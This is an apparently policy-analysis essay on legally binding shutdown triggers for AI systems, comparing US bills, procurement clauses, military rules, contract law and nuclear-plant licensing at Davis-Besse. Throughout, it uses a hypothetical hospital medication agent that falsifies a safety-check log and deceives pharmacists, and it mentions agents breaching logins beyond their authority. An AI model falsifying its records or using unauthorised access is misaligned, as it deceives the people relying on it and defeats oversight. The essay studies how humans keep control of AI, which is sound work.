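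OpenAI could answer that the agents were looking for information because someone had told them to, so they were pursuing an intended goal by unauthorised means. The draft's examples are all of systems pursuing unintended goals. OpenAI could also call a training run with scored tasks a form of structured testing. A portal may be high-stakes as a whole even if the pages an agent reads there are public and harmless.

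OpenAI probably has the better argument if an agent only read public pages too persistently. The department's argument would be much stronger if an agent got past a login on a Medicare portal and opened patients' claims, though the company could still argue that the agent was pursuing its assigned goal. An operator can avoid this dispute by naming a specific action in its own trigger, such as using a password nobody gave the agent.

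### State laws that only require a report

California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, already define deception by a model. New York's governor approved the RAISE Act on condition that legislators bring it closer to the Californian law, according to the law firm Davis Polk. Perez finds that the two laws use identical wording on deception. A developer must report a model that deceives the developer to subvert its controls or monitoring, if the model does so in a way that shows "materially increased catastrophic risk".

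*New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*, a summary by the law firm Wiley, lists three other kinds of incident, and each requires death, injury or harm from an actual catastrophe. So deception is the only kind that a developer must report before anyone is hurt. But neither state's law lets anyone interrupt the model after the report arrives. The hospital's false log would probably not be reportable, because the agent deceived the hospital rather than its developer, and skipped drug checks don't obviously make a catastrophe more likely.

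An earlier Californian bill, SB 1047, came closer to setting a shutdown trigger, but the governor vetoed it in September 2024. It would have required developers to be able to promptly shut down a model, its training and every derivative they controlled, and to state in advance, in a safety protocol, the conditions for doing so. Outsiders could then have checked whether a developer followed its own protocol. But developers would have written the conditions themselves, and Perez mentions no official with the power to order a shutdown.

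SB 1047 also required developers to consider whether a shutdown would disrupt critical infrastructure. That would protect a hospital with no fallback, but it would also give a reluctant company an excuse to keep its model running, and a stronger one as more hospitals came to depend on the model. Under the AI Kill Switch Act, CISA must consider disruption earlier, when it decides what shutdown abilities to require. It must also consider the option of moving dependent services to a backup or an earlier version. An emergency order must be proportionate to the incident, but the draft doesn't mention the damage that the halt itself might do.

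The PAUSE Act, a California bill on chatbots that also failed to become law, had a more exact trigger than any of these. If a user expressed a credible crisis twice within 72 hours, the operator would have had to stop the chatbot's replies until a human moderator had reviewed the message in context and decided what to do. Such messages are fairly easy to count, but a mandatory halt is easier to accept for a single conversation than for a model that many hospitals use.

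### Sponsors and critics

The sponsors mainly argue that AI systems now carry out transactions and control equipment, but no law requires developers to be able to stop them. At an October event, Lieu presented the bill as a targeted measure that doesn't dictate how companies build their models. Brett Guthrie, a Kentucky Republican, also supported a kill switch at the event, according to MeriTalk's *Lawmakers Say Slowing Down AI Development Is Not an Option*. Lieu's office cites an AI Policy Institute poll in which 86% of voters backed a guaranteed shutdown ability. The poll was about that general idea, so it is weak evidence of whether voters want the Secretary of Homeland Security to decide when to use it.

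The need for the ability to stop models is well supported, since OpenAI took nine days to find every model it meant to stop after the Hugging Face attack. But the sponsors overstate what the draft's power to issue orders would cover. They present the bill as a remedy for the problems exposed by Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5, which the government restricted in June. That case concerned people bypassing a model's safeguards, which isn't a covered incident. The Secretary also couldn't act on a dangerous capability alone. According to Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026), the FRONTIER Act goes further by letting the Secretary of Commerce restrict a model, including its development and internal use, when there is "an imminent catastrophic risk".

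Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, argues against the act in Reason's *'AI Kill Switch Act' Won't Stop Rogue AI*. He thinks the government is very unlikely to stop a cyberattack with such a power and far more likely to misuse it. He considers a government switch over an information technology extraordinarily dangerous if abused, and raises First Amendment concerns. Similar fears helped defeat a proposed "internet kill switch" in 2010. Thierer also warns that American developers could fall behind Chinese ones that the law doesn't bind.

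Thierer is probably right that an order would often come too late. The attack on Hugging Face lasted three days, and the Secretary would have had to learn of it, consult two other officials and make a determination before issuing an order. An order could still prevent a second attack, or stop a system that deceives its operator for weeks, as the hospital's agent might.

His fear of misuse is also reasonable, because the definition of loss of control leaves so much open. But the government has already forced one company to withdraw its models without publicly explaining why. The bill would at least tie an order to a defined incident, require a report to Congress and allow a challenge in court. It would not repeal the export-control powers used in June, however, so an administration that wanted to avoid those limits could use those powers instead.

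Thierer also expects the rules to create "a sort of false baseline of safety", in which companies meet the legal minimum and stop competing to do better. A minimum requirement for the ability to shut down might still be an improvement. The objection is stronger against the list of incidents, because a company that once halted a model over strange behaviour in a test might now keep it running if the behaviour isn't a covered incident.

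## Stop clauses in contracts for government and defence AI

A government can set a stop rule for the AI systems it uses without new legislation, by writing the rule into its policies and contracts. Two memoranda from the White House Office of Management and Budget (OMB) set the policy for US civilian agencies. *Accelerating Federal Use of AI through Innovation, Governance, and Public Trust* (2025), or M-25-21, covers how agencies use AI, and *Driving Efficient Acquisition of Artificial Intelligence in Government* (2025), or M-25-22, covers how they buy it. The General Services Administration (GSA), which arranges contracts that agencies across the government can use, has drafted a clause for suppliers, *Basic Safeguarding of Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2026). The Defense Department's Directive 3000.09 covers autonomous weapons, and experts working with the European Commission have published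 model clauses that public bodies can copy.

None of the five texts makes a caught attempt a reason to halt in itself.

| Text | What it says about stopping | Who judges | Can anyone waive it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| M-25-21 | The agency must stop high-impact AI that doesn't meet minimum practices | The agency | Yes, its Chief AI Officer, in writing |
| M-25-22 | Agencies should consider making suppliers correct unacceptable behaviour | The agency | It is only a recommendation |
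| GSA draft, March 2026 | The government may suspend use | The government | It can choose not to act |
| Directive 3000.09, 2023 version | People must be able to deactivate the weapon | Commanders and operators | The prior review can be waived in an urgent military need |
| EU model clauses, 2025 version | The supplier must correct a system that breaches the clauses | The supplier at first | The rest of the contract decides |

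These are policies and templates. A signed contract could go further, so they don't rule out that an agency has agreed to such a trigger.

### Civilian agencies

Suppose the hospital with the falsified log belonged to the US Department of Veterans Affairs. Its medication agent would probably be high-impact AI, which M-25-21 defines as AI whose output is a principal basis for decisions that significantly affect matters such as health and safety. The agency must "safely discontinue" a high-impact use that doesn't comply with minimum practices, including testing before deployment, an impact assessment, monitoring and human oversight.

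This duty depends on the agency's procedures, not on what the agent did. An agent that had behaved perfectly would have to stop if it had no impact assessment, while one that had falsified eleven safety checks could continue if the agency had followed every procedure and applied "appropriate mitigations". The memorandum also tells agencies to stop using AI when proper risk mitigation isn't possible. That might cover an agent whose deception nobody can fix, but the agency decides what is possible. M-25-21 requires a reviewer who had no part in developing the system, much as Staw and Ross advised for failing investments, but that person reviews the impact assessment and has no role in deciding what the pharmacist's discovery means.

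M-25-21's waiver rules are more carefully drafted. Only the agency's Chief AI Officer can waive a minimum practice, and the officer must explain the decision in writing, report it to OMB within 30 days and recertify it every year. The agency must also publish a summary. These steps would make it hard to excuse a system quietly, but OMB doesn't have to approve the waiver, and the officer's job includes championing the agency's AI goals. The officer can grant a waiver if compliance would create "an unacceptable impediment to critical agency operations", which becomes easier to show as the agency grows more dependent on the system. A hospital that has let its night pharmacists go, for example, could easily make that case. The officer can also exempt a pilot of limited scale and duration, but the memo sets no figure for either limit.

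M-25-22 sets stronger requirements for detecting misbehaviour than for responding to it. Contracts must let the agency test the system regularly, using data that the supplier should not be able to see. But OMB only encourages agencies to require suppliers to "rectify behavior defined as unacceptable", or to return to an earlier version if a new one performs badly. An agency could use that phrase to create a trigger by defining a false record of a safety check as unacceptable. The memorandum also requires terms that make it easier to change suppliers, which should make it easier to halt a system.

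GSA's March draft lets the government suspend an AI system until "performance issues are satisfactorily addressed", but never requires it to do so. The draft doesn't define a performance issue or specify who decides when one has been resolved. The right to suspend adds little, because standard federal contracts already let the government end an agreement for its own convenience.

The draft is stronger on evidence. A supplier must report a suspected security incident within 72 hours, send daily updates and keep the relevant logs for at least 90 days. It must also give the government a summary of the steps the system took from input to output. But GSA assigns that summary to the AI system itself, so an agent that falsified its log could also falsify its summary.

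If the government ends the contract because the system breached a set of "Unbiased AI Principles", which require it to be truthful and politically neutral, the supplier would have to pay the reasonable cost of taking the system out of service. This is the only case in which the supplier faces a specific financial consequence. The principles don't include sabotage, but the one on truthfulness covers answers to factual questions, so it might apply if the medication agent told a pharmacist that it had run a check when it hadn't.

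GSA published a revised draft for comment on 17 June in *General Services Acquisition Regulation; Acquisition of Information and Communication Technology* (2026). The supplier would now owe those costs only if it failed to fix the problem after a specific written notice, and the contract would cap them (Crowell & Moring, *GSA Issues Proposed AI Contract Clause, Seeks Feedback*, 2026). The government would keep its right to suspend use (Letson, Fuentes and Delmare, *GSA Proposes Sweeping AI Data Safeguarding Rules for LLM Contractors*, 2026).

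The revision also makes the terms harder to change. In March, GSA proposed letting the parties to an individual order rewrite several paragraphs by agreement, though not the one on suspension. The June version requires the contracting officer's written authorisation for any adjustment, according to Jenner & Block's *GSA Issues a Revised Proposed Clause Governing AI Data-Safeguarding Requirements* (2026). That should prevent casual changes, but the contracting officer acts for the buyer, so no outside party has to agree to an adjustment.

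Under the European model clauses for high-risk systems, the supplier promises the public body a stop function and the correction of faults, both of which the AI Act requires. The clauses share the Act's weakness that the supplier assesses its own product and can correct it without halting it. The clauses are voluntary and leave matters such as liability to the main contract.

### Military systems

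Both OMB memoranda exclude national security systems. M-25-21 refers readers to other policies for these, including Directive 3000.09.

The 2023 version of the directive applies the Defense Department's principle that people should be able to disengage or deactivate a deployed system that shows unintended behaviour. It also requires weapons to have clear procedures for turning their functions on and off. These are design requirements and don't oblige a commander to switch anything off.

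One provision is closer to a shutdown trigger because it sets specific limits and makes stopping the default. An autonomous weapon must complete an engagement within the time and area its commander intended, and if it can't, it must end the engagement or ask a person before continuing. But the provision relies on the weapon to detect that it is about to exceed those limits, so it offers little protection against a system that conceals what it is doing.

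Senior officials must review many autonomous weapons before development and again before fielding. The Deputy Secretary of Defense can waive this review when there is an urgent military need, but cannot waive the legal review. The waiver is easiest to obtain during a war, when a commander would also most want to keep a suspect system running.

A dispute between Anthropic and the department in early 2026 gives some idea of how a military buyer reacts when a supplier keeps control over its product. Anthropic would not let the department use Claude for mass surveillance of Americans or for fully autonomous weapons. The department said it did not intend to do either, but wanted to use Claude for all lawful purposes. It said the law and its own commanders, not a private company, should decide how it used a tool. Anthropic argued that current models weren't reliable enough for fully autonomous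 weapons and that surveillance law hadn't caught up with AI.

The government and Anthropic didn't reach agreement. Burr & Forman's *GSA Releases Draft AI Clause Ahead of Upcoming MAS Refresh* (2026) reports that the government ordered all federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's technology. According to Venable's *GSA Proposes New Contract Clause Focused on the Government Use of AI* (2026), the government also designated the company a supply chain risk, a label for suppliers it considers a security threat, and GSA removed Anthropic from its contract programmes. Anthropic challenged the designation in court.

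The dispute was about permitted uses, but the power to stop a system also came up in the litigation. Government lawyers argued that Anthropic might disable or alter Claude during military operations if it thought the military had crossed the company's limits. Anthropic replied that it could not do this once the model was running on the military's own networks. If that is right, only the military could halt the model there after a caught attempt.

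The department's worry is reasonable, since a commander can't rely on a system that a company may switch off for its own reasons. A trigger based on recorded evidence, with a military officer judging whether it had been met, would remove most of that worry, because the supplier would not have discretion over the shutdown. The dispute therefore suggests that the department will resist a supplier's power to stop a system, but it gives much less evidence about whether the department would accept a rule that it applied itself.

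Venable thinks GSA's March draft follows the same approach. The draft gave the government a licence for "any lawful Government purpose" and prohibited the system from refusing work because of the supplier's "discretionary policies". This prohibition could penalise a developer for acting on its own trigger. If OpenAI's monitoring stopped a task on a government system because the agent seemed to be exceeding its limits, the agency might call this a refusal based on company policy. OpenAI could answer that a security measure isn't a refusal to do the work, but the draft leaves this unclear. O'Brien and colleagues instead recommended a term that protects a developer that interrupts its service.

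The June version limits the licence to the work described in the contract. Lawyers disagree about whether the ban on refusals remains. Jenner & Block say it was removed, while Letson and colleagues list it among the provisions that stayed largely the same. A developer would need to resolve this disagreement before promising to interrupt a system for the government.

### What makes a trigger binding

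An agency or a hospital might make a caught attempt a shutdown trigger in its contract. If the clause provides that the operator "may" suspend the system, the operator can leave it running without breaching the contract. If the wording is "must", failing to suspend it is a breach, and the other party can claim damages. But damages normally compensate for a loss, and if the hospital runs the agent for another month and nobody is hurt, the developer has lost nothing and has earned a month's fees. A court might order the hospital to halt the agent, but only if somebody with a right under the contract asked it to.

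The parties could instead agree in advance on a payment for failing to halt. English courts refuse to enforce such a payment if it is a penalty. In *Cavendish v Makdessi* (2015), the UK Supreme Court defined a penalty as a burden on the party in breach that is "out of all proportion" to the other side's legitimate interest in performance. The court upheld a clause under which the seller of an advertising business lost the remaining instalments of the price because he had competed with the buyer in breach of contract. In a case decided with it, the court also upheld an £85 charge for overstaying in a car park. The company running the car park had suffered no direct loss, but it had a legitimate interest in making drivers leave.

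English law allows some deterrence, but only to protect an interest of the party that would receive the money. When the penalty was enforced only one time in four, the hospital that bore 40% of the loss and reread the evidence would halt only if the penalty exceeded $24 million. An insurer facing the other $30 million of the loss could probably defend a penalty of that size, but a developer that gains from continued use would find it much harder.

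American courts are usually stricter. They ask whether the sum is reasonable given the expected or actual loss, and they may not accept a large sum on the grounds that the operator usually escapes paying. A penalty large enough to change the hospital's decision may therefore be more than a court will enforce. If enforcement were certain, the threshold for changing that decision would be $6 million instead.

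A contract also has to protect its trigger from informal changes. In *MWB v Rock* (2018), a London company that had fallen behind on its office fees claimed that an employee of the office provider had agreed by telephone to a new payment schedule. The contract required both parties to sign any change, and the UK Supreme Court held that the telephone agreement, even if it happened, had no effect. Under a similar clause, a hospital manager couldn't suspend the trigger by calling the developer's account manager.

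Courts in many American states have been less willing to enforce these clauses. Benjamin Cardozo, then a judge in New York, gave the classic reason in 1919: "The clause which forbids a change, may be changed like any other." New York has since made such clauses enforceable by statute. Enforceable clauses still control only the form of a change. The hospital and the developer can cancel the trigger with a signed letter, even on the morning the pharmacist reports the log.

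A party can also lose the right to end a contract by not using it. In an English case from 2009, the Post Office could have ended a contract with Tele2, a supplier of phone cards, because Tele2 had not provided a promised guarantee. The Post Office carried on with the contract for about a year before trying to terminate it. Under the contract, delay did not count as a waiver, but the Court of Appeal held that the Post Office had chosen to continue and could no longer end the contract on that ground.

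An operator could use the same argument. Suppose the hospital reports three mismatched logs to its insurer over a year, and each time the insurer takes no action and accepts the next premium. When a fourth mismatch appears, the hospital may argue that both sides had stopped treating a mismatch as a reason to halt. The insurer can protect itself by responding to each event in writing and stating that any waiver applies only to that event.

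### How two parties cancel their own trigger

These rules only help if somebody wants to enforce the trigger. After a caught attempt, both parties to the contract may prefer to continue.

In the hospital example, the hospital bears 40% of the $50 million loss, and halting costs it $8 million. Suppose also that the developer would lose $3 million in fees during a halt, and that an insurer would pay the other $30 million of the loss.

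| | Chance of the loss is 30% | Chance of the loss is 10% |
|---|---|---|
| Hospital's gain from continuing | $8M − $6M = $2M | $8M − $2M = $6M |
| Developer's gain in fees | $3M | $3M |
| Their joint gain | $5M | $9M |
| Insurer's expected loss | $9M | $3M |
| If only the two parties must agree | They cancel the trigger | They cancel the trigger |
| If the insurer must also agree | The system halts | They can pay the insurer to agree |

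At 30%, continuing is a bad decision overall, because the insurer's expected loss is $4 million more than the hospital and the developer gain together. These two will still cancel the trigger if nobody can stop them, even if the contract makes the hospital owe the developer a large penalty. If the developer insisted on the full penalty, the hospital would halt and the developer would lose its fees. The developer does better by releasing the hospital from the penalty, perhaps in return for part of the $2 million saved.

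The insurer's consent changes the result, because the hospital and the developer would have to offer it more than $9 million and have only $5 million to gain. At 10%, they could pay the insurer its $3 million and both still come out ahead, so the system would continue, which is the better outcome at those odds. The insurer also has a reason to find out which figure is right, since it would lose money by accepting a convenient explanation. It can demand that an engineer reproduce the fault before it agrees.

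This depends on how much of the loss the insurer bears. If the policy paid at most $10 million, the insurer's expected loss at a 30% risk would be only $3 million, and the other two could afford to buy its consent. Patients and their families would bear the rest of the loss without having a say.

The simplest way to give the insurer this power is to make the halt a condition of the insurance policy, which the hospital and developer can't amend between themselves. In England, the contract between the hospital and developer could also give the insurer rights under the Contracts (Rights of Third Parties) Act 1999. Once the insurer has told the party making the promise that it accepts the term, the hospital and developer can't remove its right without its consent, unless their contract allows them to. A hospital that wanted to be able to change the term later would probably ask for that exception.

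A regulator can make the trigger a condition of the hospital's licence. A private agreement then can't remove it, and the hospital can't lawfully pay the regulator to do so. But the regulator doesn't bear the loss as an insurer does. It may waive the condition to avoid closing a ward, or refuse a sensible restart because officials fear blame if something goes wrong.

An escrow agent, a neutral party that holds money or documents until a stated event, could hold a deposit that the hospital forfeits if it fails to halt the AI agent. It could also hold the credentials that the AI agent needs to run and withdraw them when an auditor certifies a mismatch. The escrow agent doesn't have to weigh the evidence, much as the Denver clinic didn't have to decide whether a patient had relapsed. However, escrow agreements usually let the parties jointly instruct the escrow agent to release what it holds.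 If the hospital and the developer can do that, the escrow won't stop them from keeping the AI agent running, so the agreement would have to require a third signature from somebody who bears part of the loss.

An independent person who can refuse to waive a stop clause is hardest to find in the military. Commercial insurers are unlikely to cover a targeting system in wartime, and the defence department buys the system, operates it and writes the rules for its use. The department's inspector general, who investigates it from outside the chain of command, could hold the right to refuse a waiver, but the president can dismiss an inspector general.

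## Nuclear plant licences and the Davis-Besse reactor

Civil nuclear power has the outside authority that military systems lack. Every American power reactor runs under a licence from the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC). The licence sets out when the operator must shut the reactor down and how many hours it has to do so, and the operator can't change these terms without the NRC's approval. At the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio, the licence forbade any leak through the pressure boundary, the metal that holds in the reactor's hot, pressurised water, but the reactor leaked for years. By the time it stopped for inspection in February 2002, acid in the water had eaten through six inches of steel in the reactor's lid.

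### Technical specifications

The stop rules are in a part of the licence called the technical specifications. Under federal regulation, the operator derives them from the plant's safety analysis and proposes them when it applies for a licence, and the NRC can add more (eCFR, *Technical specifications*).

Some conditions in a nuclear plant's licence are safety limits on vital quantities such as pressure. If the reactor exceeds a safety limit, the operator must shut it down and may not restart it until the Nuclear Regulatory Commission agrees. Automatic devices must act before the reactor exceeds a limit.

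Limiting conditions for operation matter more from day to day. They set the minimum equipment and performance a plant must have to run. If the plant falls below the minimum, the operator must shut down or follow a remedy that the specifications allow. A condition might, for example, require two working emergency pumps and give the operator 72 hours to repair one that fails. If the repair takes longer, the operator must start shutting down. A pump counts as failed if it delivers too little water in a test, whatever the cause. The operator can't argue then that one pump is enough, because it settled that question with the NRC before the plant opened.

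The specifications also require tests and inspections to show that the plant meets its conditions. The NRC's *Operability Guidance* describes how to assess whether a piece of equipment complies. The plant's own staff make that assessment, so they partly decide whether the trigger set by a limiting condition has been met. The NRC keeps inspectors at every plant to check the staff's work, but the inspectors can look at only a fraction of what goes on.

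### A shutdown in stages

Condition 3.0.3 covers cases that the other conditions leave out, when the operator has missed a deadline and has no further instructions, or when the plant is in a state that the drafters didn't foresee. The table shows typical deadlines for a reactor running at power, counted from when the condition applies. The deadline for hot standby comes from nostem, a study site, and the last two come from the NRC's *Limiting Condition for Operation (LCO) Applicability*, which was written for one reactor design.

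| Deadline | What the operator must have done |
|---|---|
| 1 hour | Prepared for the shutdown and begun it |
| 7 hours | Reached hot standby, with the nuclear reaction stopped and the water still hot |
| 13 hours | Reached hot shutdown, with the water partly cooled |
| 37 hours | Reached cold shutdown, with the water below its ordinary boiling point |

The first hour gives staff time to arrange with the grid's dispatcher for the loss of the plant's power. The later deadlines let the metal cool slowly, which reduces the strain on it and the chance of a disturbance at the plant while some safety equipment may be out of order. A plant that reaches hot standby after two hours still has until the thirteenth hour to reach hot shutdown, so moving quickly does not bring the later deadline forward. If staff repair the fault during the shutdown, they can stop and return to full power.

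A forced shutdown has its own risks. When the NRC compared shutting down with continuing to run with degraded safety equipment, the result depended on how likely a shutdown was to interrupt the feedwater, which carries heat away from the reactor. The specifications also make exceptions where stopping the reactor would not help. For instance, if the water in the spent fuel pool falls too low, the operator must stop moving fuel in the pool, whether or not the reactor is running.

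Hospital and grid operators can fairly object that a shutdown trigger could cause a dangerously abrupt halt. Staged deadlines address much of that objection if a fallback is ready to replace the halted AI system. They also limit the delay, to 37 hours for a reactor.

### Permission to keep running

Sometimes a plant is about to miss a repair deadline when the work is nearly finished and a shutdown would add risk for no benefit. The operator can then ask the NRC for a notice of enforcement discretion, a promise not to enforce the licence condition for a short time. The NRC's *Notices of Enforcement Discretion* tells staff to objectively assess the risk of running the plant with the repair unfinished.

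The NRC's list of these waivers, *NOEDs Issued to Power Reactor Licensees*, contains 20 for 2003 but only 24 from 2015 to early December 2025, or about two a year for a fleet of more than 90 reactors. An operator can hardly count on a waiver that the NRC grants so rarely. However, the list marks only two requests since 2000 as denied. Operators may ask only when their case is strong, or drop a request when the NRC seems unconvinced, but the list gives no sign that the NRC often refuses.

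The NRC can also excuse a whole class of violations at once. *Enforcement Guidance Memorandum 2026-001* (Groom, 2026) gives the agency's staff guidance on not citing certain breaches of the fire-protection and reporting rules that involve electrical circuit breakers and similar devices. It doesn't affect the shutdown deadlines, but it is a different kind of waiver because the regulator doesn't have to consider each plant's circumstances and sign a decision about them.

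### The signs of corrosion

The FirstEnergy Nuclear Operating Company operated Davis-Besse. The reactor's lid, called the vessel head, was made of carbon steel with a thin stainless steel lining and measured 18 feet across. Sixty-nine tubes, called nozzles, passed through it. The water inside the reactor contained boric acid, which helps control the nuclear reaction but can corrode carbon steel quickly if it leaks out and stays wet. The licence allowed up to one gallon a minute of leakage from unidentified sources in the cooling system, but none through the pressure boundary, which includes the head and its nozzles. If anyone found a leak through the boundary, the plant had to shut down within 36 hours.

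*Nuclear Regulation* (2004), a report by the US Congress's auditor, GAO, traced what people at the plant and the NRC had seen before 2002. It found many warnings, and someone had explained nearly all of them.

| Sign | How people explained or treated it |
|---|---|
| In mid-1998, unidentified leakage rose from about 0.06 to as much as 0.8 gallons a minute | A relief valve was leaking |
| After FirstEnergy repaired the valve in 1999, leakage stayed at 0.15 to 0.25 gallons a minute | It was well below the limit, and the NRC judged the repair effective |
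| Staff had to clean boric acid off the air coolers 28 times between late 1998 and May 2001 | Cleaning became routine maintenance |
| Boric acid and rust clogged the filters of the radiation monitors | NRC inspectors called it a "distraction to plant personnel" |
| Photographs from 2000 showed rust-coloured boric acid on the head | The NRC believed the acid came from leaking flanges above it |

Nuclear Engineering International reported that FirstEnergy also found reddish-brown discolouration on the air coolers and thought the coolers themselves were corroding. The company later admitted that it had recognised all these problems but had seen no "collective significance" in them.

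The relief valve is the most instructive of these explanations because its leak was real and accounted for most of the increase. It also hid the smaller leak on the head. Once people had found one real cause, they stopped looking for another, even though the leak rate after the repair was still at least two and a half times what it had been before the increase. The same thing could happen at the hospital with the falsified log. If an engineer proved that the checking program timed out on four of the eleven orders, everyone might assume that it had timed out on the other seven.

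The NRC was ready to believe FirstEnergy because it rated the company a good performer, and plants with that reputation received fewer inspections and fewer questions. Two resident inspectors could have seen the photographs from 2000. Neither remembered them, but both said they would have expected FirstEnergy to clean the head before restarting. FirstEnergy recorded that it had done so, but its staff had run out of time to remove all the acid before the scheduled restart. Mainly because of the cost, FirstEnergy had also spent more than a decade putting off a modification that would have made the nozzles easier to inspect.

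### The order that the NRC drafted

In the spring of 2001, inspections at the Oconee plant in South Carolina found large cracks running around several nozzles. Such a crack could let a nozzle break off and shoot out of the reactor head, and cooling water would escape through the hole. In August the NRC issued a bulletin asking the operators of similar reactors to inspect their nozzles by 31 December or justify waiting. Every operator of a highly susceptible reactor planned to inspect by then, except those of Davis-Besse and one unit of the D.C. Cook plant. An inspection required a shutdown, and FirstEnergy, which operated Davis-Besse, wanted to wait for the refuelling stop it had scheduled for 31 March 2002.

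The NRC had strong reasons to suspect a leak. All six other reactors from the same manufacturer had cracked nozzles and leakage, FirstEnergy hadn't recently looked at all of its nozzles, and one of its own managers agreed that cracks and leaks were likely. In September the NRC's staff assessed the proposed delay against five safety principles and concluded that Davis-Besse met only one, and they later decided it probably didn't meet that one either. On 21 November the NRC's commissioners received a draft order to shut the plant down by the end of the year.

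Near the end of the month the NRC told FirstEnergy about the order and asked whether the company could do anything to make it unnecessary. The next day FirstEnergy offered to shut the reactor down by 16 February, to run it seven degrees Fahrenheit cooler until then, and to assign a particular member of the control-room staff to start emergency cooling if a nozzle failed. The NRC accepted within days. One of its officials later called the measures "window dressing". NRC staff had thought the emergency-cooling assignment important, but FirstEnergy had meant to give the job to someone who already had other duties.

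The NRC supported its decision with a risk estimate. It put the chance that a cracked nozzle would cause a serious loss of water at about 1 in 50 a year. It used FirstEnergy's own figure of about 1 in 370 for the chance that such an accident would damage the reactor's core. Multiplying the two gives about 1 in 18,500 a year, and the NRC put the added risk for the seven weeks at roughly 1 in 200,000. Its guidance on changing a licence generally rules out any change that adds more than 1 in 100,000 a year, and the yearly estimate was more than five times that limit. NRC officials told GAO that the risk was acceptable because it was temporary, and that they had allowed much higher risks at other plants. GAO's consultants thought the estimate was too low because it left out corrosion.

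### What the Inspector General found

The NRC's Inspector General, who investigates the agency from within, concluded in December 2002 that the NRC had made the decision "in large part" to spare FirstEnergy the cost of an early shutdown. The report said the NRC also seemed to have set an unreasonably high standard, demanding absolute proof of a safety problem before it would close a plant. The official responsible for the order had told investigators that he never intended to issue it, because he thought he lacked a legal basis.

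The commissioners rejected most of the Inspector General's findings. Meserve (2003), the agency's chairman, replied for them in *Report on NRC's Regulation of Davis-Besse*. He wrote that the staff had agreed unanimously that seven more weeks of operation posed no significant safety concern, and that the bulletin had always allowed an operator to justify a later date. No senior official remembered the doubts that the Inspector General reported, and the commissioners were certain that the agency would have issued the shutdown order if FirstEnergy hadn't made its case. Meserve conceded that the staff should have documented their reasons sooner and made sure they understood what FirstEnergy was offering.

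Meserve's best argument is that the staff were right about the question they were considering. They had predicted how badly the nozzles would be cracked, and the inspection confirmed it. Nobody at the NRC was considering a hole in the lid, because nobody there knew about one. But the Inspector General's point about costs is also hard to dismiss. GAO looked for records that would support or refute it and found none. The NRC hadn't documented the meeting at which it made the decision, and it took a year to send FirstEnergy its reasons.

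### The cavity and the penalties

The reactor stopped on 16 February 2002. In early March, after removing about 900 pounds of boric acid from the head, FirstEnergy's staff found three cracked nozzles and a pineapple-sized cavity next to one of them. Only the stainless steel lining held back the water, and it had begun to bulge and crack. If the lining had burst and the backup systems had failed, the core would probably have melted. Two years later, the NRC preliminarily estimated that the reactor could have run for another two to thirteen months before the head failed.

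The NRC acted much more firmly once the cavity was found than it had when it only suspected a problem. It required FirstEnergy to get its approval before restarting the reactor, which it withheld for two years. FirstEnergy had to replace the head, fix the programmes that should have caught the corrosion, and show that its managers now put safety ahead of production. The shutdown cost the company about $640 million.

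In 2005 the NRC fined FirstEnergy $5.45 million. The next year the company agreed to pay $28 million to avoid prosecution by the Justice Department, and accepted that prosecutors could prove its employees had knowingly misled the NRC when they argued that the plant was safe to run past 2001. Together, the two sums were about 5% of the cost of the stoppage. An operator that compared only these figures might conclude that successfully misleading the regulator costs little. FirstEnergy did not succeed, and the delay probably made the repair more expensive, but the managers who wanted to wait for the refuelling stop didn't expect to find a hole.

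### Where the rule failed

The rule against leaks through the pressure boundary was clear and bound FirstEnergy, but it failed because the 36 hours it allowed for shutting down began only when somebody found a leak. The staff could inspect the nozzles properly only with the reactor off, so the NRC needed a shutdown to get the proof required to order one. GAO called this a Catch-22. The NRC disputed that it had demanded absolute proof, but Meserve accepted that the staff couldn't base an order on this rule unless they had established a leak. The staff had drafted their order on the broader ground that the plant might be hazardous, which left them free to accept FirstEnergy's assurances rather than issue the order.

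FirstEnergy controlled nearly everything that could have established that there was a leak, because it decided when to shut the reactor down, how thoroughly to clean and inspect the reactor head, and what to record afterwards. David Lochbaum, a nuclear engineer at the Union of Concerned Scientists, told Ideastream Public Media (2002) that in 1998 the boric acid had been so thick that staff couldn't see the metal underneath. He thought finding acid where the plant's design did not allow it should have been enough to raise an alarm. A shutdown rule based on the acid would have worked better than the one based on the leak, since anyone who looked could see the acid.

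The strict leakage rule depended on a fact that nobody could observe while the reactor ran, and the inspection requirements made this worse. They didn't oblige anyone to remove the insulation above the head, so an operator could pass the required inspection without seeing all of the head's nozzles. The other leakage rule, a limit of one gallon a minute, relied on daily measurements but was far too lax. The NRC had set it in 1973 based on what instruments could detect at the time. FirstEnergy later estimated that the nozzle beside the cavity leaked 0.025 gallons a minute, a fortieth of the limit.

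The record contains no waiver because the NRC never found a violation to waive. If FirstEnergy had admitted to a leak, it would have needed a notice of enforcement discretion to keep running, with a formal decision and an entry on a public list. By keeping the leak unproven, it got seven extra weeks through letters and meetings. Any trigger with strict waiver rules has this serious weakness, since an operator can avoid the rules by disputing the facts. GAO recommended that the NRC write specific guidance for deciding when to shut down a plant, including what evidence is good enough. The NRC refused, saying its existing guidance was sufficient, though it did order more thorough inspections of vessel heads.

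### Reactors that do shut down

Davis-Besse is well known because it was an unusual case. In the 28 years to 2004, the NRC ordered only one operating reactor to close, after it found control-room staff asleep at the Peach Bottom plant in Pennsylvania in 1987. This does not necessarily mean that enforcement was weak, because the technical specifications are meant to work without an order. Operators shut down under them often enough that the NRC's reporting rules have a separate category for it. FirstEnergy itself shut down Davis-Besse in 1999, partly to investigate leakage that was still within the limit.

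The list of waivers is further evidence that the conditions are binding. An operator that could ignore the deadline would have no reason to ask the NRC for a few more hours, and the list includes a waiver for Davis-Besse from December 2022. Many of these conditions concern equipment that passes or fails a test, such as a pump or a diesel generator, so a dispute about the facts rarely lasts longer than the deadline. The record supports stop rules of this kind much more strongly than rules that depend on the operator looking for evidence it would rather not find.

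### Leaks and intentions

Engineers can measure a leak rate and calculate how much damage it will do, but they have no unit for an AI system's intention and no way to calculate the harm that will follow from it. Inspectors who disagree about a leak can measure it again. If engineers disagree about whether an agent meant to deceive the pharmacist, they may have nothing to examine beyond the log they have all read. Safety engineers also know from tests how fast boric acid corrodes steel, whereas nobody has a comparable figure for how often an agent that falsifies a drug check goes on to do something worse.

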